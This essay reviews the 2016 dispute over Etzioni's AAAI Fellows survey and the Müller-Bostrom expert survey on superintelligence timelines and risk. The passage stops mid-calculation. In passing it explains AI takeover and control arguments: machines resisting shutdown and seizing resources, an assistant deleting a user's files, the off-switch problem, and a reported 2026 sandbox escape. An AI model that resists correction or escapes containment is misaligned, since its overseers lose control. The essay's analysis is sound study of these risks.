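# The 2016 dispute over whether AI experts consider superintelligence a threat

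## Background: Bostrom's book and the survey behind it

In late 2016 three researchers argued in the magazine MIT Technology Review over whether experts in artificial intelligence (AI) see superintelligent machines as a threat to humanity. Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote in September that they do not, citing his one-question survey of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had answered the survey, replied in November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had never asked anyone about a threat.

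The dispute was about Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and a survey that takes up a few pages of its first chapter. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In 2012 and 2013, he and another philosopher, Vincent C. Müller, asked four groups of experts when machines would reach roughly human level and what the consequences would be. Etzioni complained that such surveys were Bostrom's main source of data on the subject.

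### Terms

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in nearly every area that matters. Etzioni gave the AAAI Fellows a slightly different wording from Bostrom, which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creativity in science. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces that wording. Both definitions set a very high standard, which a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not meet because it is good at only one thing.

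High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is a lower bar. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term on purpose. "Singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" already belonged to particular camps, and they feared that researchers outside those camps would refuse to answer. The definition still gave trouble. One expert wrote back unable to say what a typical human is, and the authors later thought that they should have explained "most": most professions, or the professions that most working people do? (Later surveys by AI Impacts kept the name HLMI but required the machine to outperform humans at every task.)

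An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and severe loss of humanity's future. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) describes the second possibility as a disaster so great that humanity cannot recover.

### What Bostrom argued

Bostrom starts from an analogy. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends on people, because people are cleverer. If people build machines that surpass them in general intelligence, humanity's fate could come to depend on the machines in the same way. People's one advantage is that they build the machines, and most of the book is about why that may not be enough.

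The first part of Bostrom's case concerns speed. Brundage (2015) explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, that Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving the system ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). At first the effort comes from human developers, but past a crossover point most of it comes from the system itself. Each gain in intelligence then increases the effort and brings the next gain sooner, unless the difficulty rises just as fast. Bostrom calls such a runaway an intelligence explosion, and thinks it might put a single project so far ahead of its rivals that the project could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were.

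Bostrom relies on two theses about the goals a superintelligent machine would have. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have a goal that people would consider worthwhile. Brundage's example is an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count blades of grass. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals intact and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly any final goal. The grass-counting agent, for example, would have reason to resist being switched off and to acquire other people's land.

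Together, the theses make a careless choice of goal dangerous even if nobody intends harm. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, gave the example of an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" that entombs them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. The philosopher Gregor Betz mapped the reasoning in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017). Its central thesis is that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. The default outcome is what happens if nobody solves what Bostrom's book calls the control problem, which is how to govern what a superintelligence does. Bostrom suspects that people will get only one attempt at solving it.

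Most of the objections that Brundage collected in 2015 concern Bostrom's claims about speed. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, because intelligence consists of many separate skills that can't all be improved in one place. Katja Grace, a researcher, found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology reliably speeds it up, which weakens the case for the numerator in Bostrom's fraction. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suggested that exponentially growing complexity might limit AI, as it perhaps has limited brains. Brundage agreed that Bostrom had not settled the matter, but still thought that the book had demolished the view that one can ignore the risk for now. That seems right as far as it goes, because the objections make a sudden takeover by one machine less likely but don't refute the two theses about goals.

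Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence arriving by a particular date. He says in the preface that it seems somewhat likely to arrive sometime this century, but that the book does not argue that AI is "on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

### How the press told it

On 1 May 2014, shortly before the book was published, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote an article in The Independent with Stuart Russell, who would answer Etzioni two years later. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned how to avoid the risks. Elon Musk then promoted *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended the book, a dense work of analytic philosophy that became a New York Times best-seller.

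Press coverage emphasized extinction. The Irish Times' editors introduced an interview with Bostrom, *Is artificial intelligence the greatest threat to humankind?*, by saying that AI could lead to human extinction, and the article opens with serious thinkers for whom computers taking over is "not a matter of if, but when". In July 2016, two months before Etzioni's article, the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* reported that runaway superintelligence topped the list of existential threats at Bostrom's institute. Khatchadourian thought that both sides had been reduced to caricatures because the debate took place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in journals, with headlines about either doom or a reprieve from it. Many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction. One compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Etzioni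 had already spoken of a "Frankenstein complex".

People most often misunderstood the timeline. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to correct this in December 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to, and wanted research to start early because they thought it would need several decades. Brundage noticed the same confusion in op-eds that tried to debunk Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do. Bostrom would have agreed with much of the list. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), an interview for the book's publisher, Oxford University Press, he described existing AI as mostly specialised systems for jobs like playing chess or ranking search results.

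In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) paid crowd workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots in 30 years of the New York Times. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI grew to more than triple its 1980s level. That trend is based on only 231 mentions in three decades of one newspaper, and a single worker's label was enough for a paragraph to count.

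Another complaint concerned who was giving the warnings. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traced public statements from 2014 to 2018 into government policy documents and concluded that people eminent in other fields had shaped the debate while AI experts were largely absent. This description fits Hawking and Musk, but not Russell, who co-authored a leading AI textbook and put his name to the warning from the start. Still, a newspaper reader in 2015 could reasonably have wondered what the rest of the field thought. The best-known attempt to find out was the survey by Müller and Bostrom.

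### Whom Müller and Bostrom asked

They invited four groups, by email wherever they had addresses, and sent up to two reminders at ten-day intervals.

| Group | Who they were | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% |
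| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

Overall, 31 percent of the people invited replied, but the rate ranged from nearly two-thirds in the AGI group to a tenth in the Greek association. People who answer a survey may differ from those who do not, and the fewer who answer, the more this can skew the results. A likely reason for the range, according to Müller and Bostrom, is that people in the PT-AI and AGI groups knew them as organisers or hosts of the conferences, while most of the other experts had probably never heard of them. They also wrote again to 28 people who had not replied, and got three more answers.

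The groups also differed in outlook. Müller and Bostrom described the PT-AI people as mostly theorists, often sceptical of claims that AI would progress easily. The AGI people mostly did technical work and were committed to pursuing general AI. The Greek association admitted only published researchers, and the TOP100 were senior, mostly technical and often American. Of the 170 replies, 107 came from computer scientists and 20 from philosophers. A few people belonged to more than one group, and their replies were counted once for each group, so there were slightly fewer than 170 respondents.

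### What they asked and what came back

After a warm-up question about which research approaches might lead to HLMI, there were three that mattered.

For the question about dates, respondents had to assume that scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption" and give the years by which they would see a 10, a 50 and a 90 percent probability that HLMI exists. They could choose any year up to 5000, or tick "never". For the next question, they had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". This is the survey's stand-in for superintelligence. It is somewhat weaker than the definition Etzioni used, which covers practically every field rather than most professions. The table gives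 the median answers.

| Group | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% by | 90% by | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The TOP100 group's median year for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was 2050, meaning that half of those who named a year chose 2050 or earlier and half chose 2050 or later. For all respondents together, the median was 2040 and the mean, or average, was 2081. Respondents could not pick a year before 2012 but could pick one centuries away, and a few such distant answers make the mean much later while barely changing the median. The median is therefore clearly the better summary for dates.

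Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. Only 2 people answered "never" for a 10 percent chance and 7 for a 50 percent chance, but 28 people, about one in six, did so for a 90 percent chance. Counting those 28 answers as later than any year would have made the median for a 90 percent chance later than 2075.

The overall row needs some care because 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI group. Its median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's, while the medians of the other three groups lie between 2048 and 2050. The most-cited researchers gave superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI. The AGI group gave it 90 percent, which did much to raise the overall figure to 75 percent.

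Bostrom wrote in the book that these dates agreed with other surveys, but one earlier poll gave a different result. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people who answered, 50 said more than 50 years and another 50 said never. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a stricter standard than being able to do most professions, so the two results may not contradict each other.

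### One in three or one in five

The last main question bears most directly on the 2016 dispute. Müller and Bostrom again had respondents assume that HLMI will exist, and asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Each respondent divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes. This time the table gives mean responses.

| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
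|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

In the summary of their paper, Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result at about one in three. That figure is the sum of the 13 and 18 percent in the bottom row of the results table, or 31 percent. The row averages all 170 replies (the response rate was also 31 percent), so groups with more replies count for more. The two conference groups supplied 115 of the replies and were much more worried than the others, with means of 35 and 36 percent. The TOP100 group's mean for a bad outcome was 21 percent, including 8 points for existential catastrophe, and the Greek researchers' was 19 percent. Weighted by number of replies, the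 mean was about 36 percent for the conference groups and about 20 percent for the rest.

For leading technical researchers, one in five is the better number, and it is based on 29 people. Müller and Bostrom published the figures for each group and pointed out the gap between what they called the theoretical and the technical groups, but their summary combined them. Muehlhauser's 2014 article used the TOP100 figures, including the 8 percent.

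Both numbers are averages of the probabilities respondents gave. "One in three" does not mean that a third of experts expected things to go badly, and an 8 percent mean does not show that the typical respondent put the chance of catastrophe near 8 percent. If 25 of the 29 had said 2 percent and the other 4 had said 46, the mean would still have been about 8. The question also assumed that HLMI would exist, so respondents who doubted this had to set their doubt aside. Their overall chance of a catastrophe from HLMI would be their answer multiplied by the probability that HLMI arrives. Müller and Bostrom present the result as the impact of superintelligence, but the question was about HLMI, and someone who expected human-level machines and nothing beyond them would have answered with those in mind.

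In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie had already polled 67 British and American computer scientists on questions that included the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

### What the authors made of it

Müller and Bostrom stressed that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts, "not to get well-founded predictions". They knew that forecasts of AI have a poor record and tend to place it about 25 years after the forecast is made. They still concluded that if experts think superintelligence is likely within decades and quite possibly bad, that is reason enough to study its impact now. They also gave an argument that did not depend on the survey, saying they knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI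 would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity.

Bostrom was more guarded in the book. He wrote that the samples were small and perhaps unrepresentative, and that the opinions themselves were unreliable, so the surveys supported only the weak conclusion that the topic "is worth a closer look". He also disagreed with the respondents. He thought superintelligence was more likely to follow soon after HLMI than they did, and he expected the outcome to be either extremely good or extremely bad. The respondents' median estimate left only a 10 percent chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2075, and Bostrom thought 10 percent was too low even for 2100.

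## Etzioni's case: few experts expect superintelligence soon

Oren Etzioni wrote about dangerous machines twenty years before Bostrom's book came out. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. They borrowed Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and asked how an agent should resolve conflicts between its goals and the need to avoid harm.

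By 2014 Etzioni was running the Allen Institute for AI, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had just set up. According to Scientific American's October 2016 interview with Etzioni, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Allen intended the institute partly to counter the message that AI could threaten humanity. Etzioni was therefore not a neutral pollster, and neither was Bostrom, whose own institute studied existential risks.

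### Intelligence without autonomy

In December 2014 Etzioni answered Musk and Hawking in an essay, which the blog post *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) reprints at length. He mainly argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with autonomy. They assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will develop its own goals and will. Etzioni thought this no more likely than a calculator starting to make its own calculations. Some programs, such as computer viruses, act autonomously but aren't intelligent. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, was impressive at one task but had no autonomy.

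After Hawking said that full AI could end the human race, Etzioni replied that its arrival within 25 years was "far less likely than an asteroid striking the earth and annihilating us". Impacts on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs come roughly once in a hundred million years, so taken literally, this puts the chance of full AI by 2039 below one in a million, though he presumably didn't mean it literally. He also warned, in the excerpts in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that unjustified fears could lead people to constrain AI and so lose advances that would save lives.

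The argument about autonomy may rebut some newspaper coverage, but it doesn't rebut Bostrom, who assumes that people, not the machine, choose its final goal and sees the danger in the machine pursuing that goal too well. A reader of the forum LessWrong raised a similar objection in the comments under SeekingEternity's *Etzioni* (2014), where he or she thought that a program that only solves problems on request would need just one added loop of code to become an agent. Another commenter was less sure, and wanted a far more rigorous demonstration that general intelligence brings autonomy with it before expecting somebody like Etzioni to accept the point.

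In a 2017 lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Etzioni himself gave a good example of the problem. He imagined telling a digital assistant to free up space on his hard drive, only for it to delete a dataset that took years to assemble, then his funding proposal and every copy of it. The assistant does what he told it to do, but lacks the common sense to know what counts as harm. The AI that keeps people safe and happy in concrete coffins makes the same mistake on a larger scale. Etzioni wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch. Bostrom would have asked how long the switch would stay impregnable if the machine were cleverer than its makers and had a reason to keep running.

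None of this went into the 2016 article, where Etzioni argued almost entirely from timing.

### The complaint about Bostrom's data

Etzioni opened *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* with headlines from the press. The Guardian had compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, and Newsweek had announced that AI was coming and could wipe us out. He thought that Musk and Hawking had fuelled such headlines, but that they were based on the work of one man, Bostrom.

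The bomb image was Bostrom's own. *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, a report on the article by the bioethics site BioEdge, quotes more of the passage. Bostrom admits that people can hardly tell when the bomb will go off, but adds that anybody who listened closely would hear "a faint ticking sound". That sentence makes the explosion sound close even though Bostrom claims not to know the date, so Etzioni had some reason to blame him for the tone of the coverage.

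Etzioni's more serious complaint was that Bostrom assessed a risk without proper data. He wrote that risk assessment is a job for actuaries and mocked Bostrom as the world's first prominent "actuarial philosopher". Bostrom's book has more than 300 pages of what Etzioni called "philosophical arguments, fables, and metaphors", but its main data on when human-level AI would arrive were the pooled results of four surveys. Etzioni objected that Bostrom gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions, and did not account for his reliance on data collected in Greece.

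These objections apply to the book more than to the survey. Müller and Bostrom's paper gives both the rates and the wording, and the Greek association supplied only 26 of the 170 replies. Etzioni missed a better objection, that the AGI group supplied 72. He also passed over the TOP100 group, which is strange because he said he wanted a more accurate picture of what leading researchers thought.

### What the Fellows answered

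In early March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous, one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, a title it gives for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Within about a week, 80 Fellows (41 percent) had replied. They seem to have chosen from four preset answers rather than entered a year, though AI Impacts could not rule out that Etzioni grouped the answers afterwards.

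| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

(Etzioni published only the percentages, but with 80 replies the numbers follow from them.)

*The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016), an article based on an interview with Etzioni, dates the poll to "this summer". Etzioni's own article dates it to early March, which is almost certainly right. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol that same month, so the Fellows had little or no time to take that result into account.

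Although the survey was anonymous, 44 of the 80 respondents chose to identify themselves. Etzioni named four: deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, roboticist Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig of Google, and Ed Feigenbaum of Stanford, a Turing Award winner. He did not report their individual answers, so the names are good evidence that eminent people took part, but not of what any of them believed in 2016 about superintelligence or its dangers.

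Some Fellows added comments, and Etzioni printed three. One wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another pointed out that AI has to compete with millions of years of evolution, and that programs built for a single purpose do not cope with a world that isn't neatly divided into single problems. The third called Bostrom a professional scaremonger whose institute existed to find threats to humanity, and was "tempted to refer to him as the 'Donald Trump' of AI". Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for printing that remark. He might have done better to discuss the first comment, because a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2500 had to choose the same answer as one who expected it in 2045. Carmichael reports that many would have said "several centuries from now" if given the option, but the single printed comment is the only direct evidence for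 this.

The Fellows survey has a better sample of senior researchers than Müller and Bostrom's. Etzioni heard from 80 Fellows, while only 29 of the TOP100 group had answered, and his response rate was higher too. But he learned less from each respondent, because Müller and Bostrom had asked for dates at three levels of probability, while he asked for one answer and no probabilities. A Fellow who saw a 30 percent chance of superintelligence by 2041 would presumably have ticked "more than 25 years", as would one who saw no chance before 2100.

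A small minority of six Fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years. Their answer is hard to reconcile with Etzioni's asteroid comparison.

Etzioni also asked about superintelligence, a harder milestone than human-level AI, which is what the dates he took from Bostrom's book are for. He later confused the two himself. A month after the article appeared, he told Scientific American that he had asked the Fellows when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense", although his question had been about something much smarter than the best human minds. Someone could easily expect human-level AI by 2040 and superintelligence much later, or never.

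### What programs could not do in 2016

Etzioni admitted in the article that surveys have limited scientific value and are "notoriously sensitive" to question wording and the choice of respondents. He defended using one because Bostrom had turned to surveys first, and he argued that if polls were going to count, they should at least be polls of the right people.

Etzioni also pointed to the limits of existing technology. Programs had mastered chess and Go, but none had scored above 60 percent on an eighth-grade science test, or above 48 percent on a test of working out what ambiguous sentences mean. The Allen Institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could take the science test, and more than 780 teams had worked on it for several months. Even the 60 percent score overstated the programs' ability, because the test included only the multiple-choice questions and the best systems answered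 many of them by a kind of educated guessing. Asked whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducts electricity best, a program could choose the bat because "iron" and "electricity" appear together in many documents, without any concept of a conductor.

These results were a fair corrective to excitement about AlphaGo, but they make a weak forecast because a score from one year cannot show how fast scores are rising. Etzioni partly conceded this in the article, writing that extrapolating was difficult because nobody had a quantitative measurement of how close AI was to human-level intelligence. In the Scientific American interview, however, he called the science test a "realistic and quantitative assessment of where we are today".

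Etzioni's own guesses about the date varied widely during 2016. He told GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, that the existential risk was "way overblown" and hundreds of years in the future. He told Scientific American that such risks were decades away, if not centuries. Carmichael reports him as saying that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. All three guesses fit the answer most Fellows gave, which covers a wide range of dates.

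### From a date to a threat

Etzioni's argument, with its headline and subtitle, runs like this:

1. The Fellows of the AAAI are the people who should know.
2. Of those who replied, 67.5 percent expect superintelligence in more than 25 years and 25 percent never expect it, so 92.5 percent place it "beyond the foreseeable horizon".
3. Therefore few experts believe that AI is a threat to humanity.
4. Besides, people who predict doom often fail to consider AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents.

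Etzioni asked experts when superintelligence would arrive and concluded from their answers that few were afraid of it. His conclusion follows only if nothing more than 25 years away can count as a threat, or if researchers who expect superintelligence later than that also expect it to be harmless. He argued for neither premise in the article, and he had no data on the second because he hadn't asked the researchers whether they expected superintelligence to be harmful.

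Etzioni's phrase "beyond the foreseeable horizon" makes the gap easy to overlook. No Fellow had chosen that wording. Twenty-five years was the highest boundary among the four answers, and Etzioni treated it as the limit of what anybody can foresee.

The claim about a threat appears in the headline and subtitle, and most of the article is more careful. Etzioni closes by saying that the available data do not support predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon, which is a reasonable summary of his results. He also lists "the potential risk of superintelligence" among the valid concerns about AI. According to the subtitle, as MIT Technology Review reproduces it, few of "the people who should really know" believe that AI threatens humanity. Editors often write such lines, so this one may not be Etzioni's. But he lists the article under its original headline among the selected works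 on his University of Washington page, which suggests he did not object much to the headline.

Etzioni's case is much stronger as an argument about urgency, and he gave more detail in interviews that autumn. He told Scientific American that when Musk, Hawking and Gates speak of catastrophe they always include an "eventually" or a "could", and that the public never hears the qualifier. He agreed with the qualified claim, saying it was "absolutely" possible that AI would spell doom for the human race over a thousand years. He objected to letting that possibility distract people from the effects of AI on jobs and weapons, which were already real problems. Politicians and newspaper readers have limited attention for AI. If the press had persuaded them that the danger was close, and the most senior people in the field thought it was not, someone needed to tell them.

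The point about benefits is part of this argument, though it looks like an afterthought in the article. Etzioni had worried since 2014 that frightened people would hold the technology back. In the 2017 lecture he used figures to illustrate the harm that might do. He said that more than 30,000 people a year were dying on American highways, many of them in accidents that better technology could prevent, and that doctors' errors were the third-leading cause of death in the country's hospitals. He quoted his colleague Eric Horvitz, who liked to say that the absence of AI was already killing people.

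The Fellows survey supports this version of the case. Since 74 of 80 senior researchers expected superintelligence after 2041 or never, a reader whom the Guardian had frightened in 2016 could reasonably stop worrying about the next ten years. The survey does not show that researchers could also put off working on the problem. Bostrom and Muehlhauser thought they could not, since the work might itself take decades. Etzioni also gave no evidence that concern about superintelligence was taking attention away from jobs or weapons.

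He did not always put the choice so fairly. When he cited the survey to Scientific American, he allowed that the Fellows could be wrong, then asked whom one should trust, "the people with their hands on the pulse or Hollywood?" That choice left out the experts Müller and Bostrom had polled.

### Three headlines and two retellings

The magazine later changed the article's headline. The article came out on 20 September 2016 as "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", and its web address still contains those words. *Bostrom S.A.I.?*, a Steemit blog post that describes the survey as just released, cites the article as "Are the Experts Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence?" By November 2019, when AI Impacts looked it up, the headline had become "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".

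The last version of the headline is milder than the first and harder to refute, because whether it is true depends on how much of a threat the reader had in mind. But it still attributes a view about the threat to the experts, and Etzioni had asked them only when they expected superintelligence. A headline such as "Most experts think superintelligence is more than 25 years away, if it comes at all" would have matched the survey and probably drawn no reply.

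Other writers took the claim further. BioEdge reported that 92 percent of those surveyed "thought that it was beyond the foreseeable horizon", as if the Fellows had said so. The Steemit post introduced the survey by saying that most practising scientists in the area think the idea of a self-motivating, greater-than-human AI is fiction, although only a quarter of the Fellows had answered "never".

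### Etzioni in 2026

Etzioni continued to argue that people overestimate how close machines are to human intelligence. He published an article in 2020 on the warning signs that human-level AI is near, and another in 2022 called *AI's progress isn't the same as creating human intelligence in machines*.

In October 2026, Etzioni published *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*, about a debate on AI risk that the two had held for a New York Post video. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, had signed the 2014 warning with Hawking and Russell. Around 2017, the Seattle radio station KUOW had hosted him and Etzioni together as two experts with "a more optimistic view" than Musk's. In the New York Post debate, they disagreed over whether rogue AI or human error explained an incident in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI system broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Human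 error fits what Etzioni has said since 2014, that AI is a tool and that people are responsible for what it does.

They also agreed that leaving AI companies to regulate themselves won't work, and that AI systems should get only the access they need. The second point fits poorly with Etzioni's view in 2014, when he reassured readers that intelligent software had little or no autonomy, because such software wouldn't need its access restricted. It is much closer to his view in 1994, when he wanted credible means of making autonomous agents safe before society had to live with them.

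Etzioni's view on jobs has hardly changed. In 2016 he told GeekWire that automation would take jobs and that society had an obligation to look after the people who lost them. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (August 2026), he agreed with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base that pays for the safety net, though he thought two of Gates's three remedies would fail.

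## Dafoe and Russell's case: the survey never asked about a threat

Six weeks after Etzioni's article, on 2 November 2016, MIT Technology Review published a reply by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell. Russell was one of the 80 Fellows in Etzioni's results. Dafoe was helping to run a much larger survey of AI researchers, in which he and his colleagues did ask about harm. AI Impacts later summarised that survey's results.

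Dafoe and Russell did not dispute Etzioni's numbers, only what he concluded from them. A reader of his subtitle would assume that he had asked experts whether AI is a threat, and that Bostrom had not. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom had asked the field's most-cited researchers about harm, while Etzioni "did not ask anyone at all".

### How Russell came to count as unworried

Russell had answered Etzioni's question with "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's reasoning, this made Russell one of the experts who did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity, even though he had signed the 2014 warning with Hawking.

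Etzioni would have had to count Bostrom the same way. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom thought the median dates in his own survey were too early. If he had been a Fellow of the AAAI, he would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" too. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, so there must be something wrong with a method that counts him as unworried.

Russell's case shows only that someone can expect superintelligence after 2041 and still be very worried about it, so Etzioni could not infer a lack of worry from the dates. Russell was one of 54 Fellows who gave that answer, and we can't tell from his case what the other 53 thought. Dafoe and Russell wrote that "presumably" many other respondents would also be surprised to be told that they saw no threat. That was a guess, as Etzioni's conclusion had been, and Etzioni's original headline might even have been true of the Fellows.

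Dafoe and Russell also accused Etzioni of setting a trap by designing a survey on which people could be expected to choose "more than 25 years", then declaring 25 years to be the limit of what anyone can foresee. The survey did work out this way, but there is no sign that he planned it. He used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and 25 years is an ordinary cutoff. The accusation also seems inconsistent with their article's complaint about ad hominem attacks.

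### An argument that needs no date

Their second objection was that Etzioni had attacked the wrong part of *Superintelligence*, its survey of dates. They thought the book had been influential because Bostrom explains clearly why superintelligent AI could have "arbitrarily negative consequences" and why people should start on the problem well in advance. If every date in the book were wrong by a century, the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses would be just as plausible, and only the time left for dealing with the problem would change.

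Muehlhauser had made the same point in his 2014 article for the World Economic Forum, where he also gave two examples of relevant objections. The technical problem of making such machines safe may look less daunting after a few more decades of research, or governments may cooperate once the danger is nearer, as they did in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Either would be a reason to worry less regardless of when HLMI arrives, but Etzioni made neither argument in his article.

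Dafoe and Russell named four eminent scientists who had pointed to the risks of intelligent machines: Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky. As far as they knew, none had said that superintelligence was imminent. They added that "even Oren Etzioni" had acknowledged the challenges, probably referring to his 1994 paper on safe agents. The list supports their point that people can take the danger seriously without expecting it soon, but it is much weaker evidence of expert opinion in 2016, since all four scientists were dead by the time Etzioni ran his poll.

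Dafoe and Russell, like Bostrom, were worried about a machine with a badly chosen goal, not one that becomes conscious and turns malevolent, as press coverage often suggested. They described the danger as an "optimization process" that is more intelligent than the people who gave it its objective. Such a system looks for whatever action best achieves that objective. Its actions could be unpredictable, and people might be unable to undo them. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Wiener had described this problem in 1960 and that it was still unsolved.

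Russell was working on part of it himself. Muehlhauser's former institute, MIRI (2016), listed the reply to Etzioni in its December newsletter alongside *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper by Russell and three colleagues. They showed that whether an AI agent lets people correct it depends closely on how uncertain it is about its own objective. An agent that is certain of its objective has nothing to gain from being switched off. If it is uncertain, a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something wrong, which gives it a reason to let the person go ahead. Building the impregnable off switch that Etzioni wanted on every AI system would require this kind of work.

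### Whether the two surveys agree

Dafoe and Russell's boldest claim is that Etzioni's results are "entirely consistent with the ones Bostrom cites". They say their "detailed analysis" shows this, but that analysis doesn't seem to be publicly available. The website of Russell's research centre at Berkeley lists the MIT Technology Review article without an accompanying analysis.

They do give a short version of the argument in the article. More than half of Bostrom's respondents, they write, gave a date more than 25 years away for even a 50 percent chance of human-level intelligence. Superintelligence is harder, so one would expect most researchers to put it more than 25 years away as well. Their claim about the dates holds comfortably for the TOP100 group, whose median was 2050. For all respondents together, the claim depends on the starting year, because their median of 2040 was 27 years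 away in 2013, when the last groups answered, but only 24 years away when the Fellows answered.

A better test is to use the published medians to estimate the chance of superintelligence by 2041, 25 years after the Fellows survey. Suppose a researcher gave the TOP100 group's median answer to every question in 2013. That researcher would see a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2024 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. He or she would also see a 5 percent chance that superintelligence follows HLMI within 2 years and a 50 percent chance that it follows within 30.

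The answers only fix a few points, so assume that the probability rises in a straight line between them. From 2024 to 2050 the chance that HLMI exists climbs by 40 percentage points in 26 years. By 2041, 17 of those years have passed, and the chance has reached

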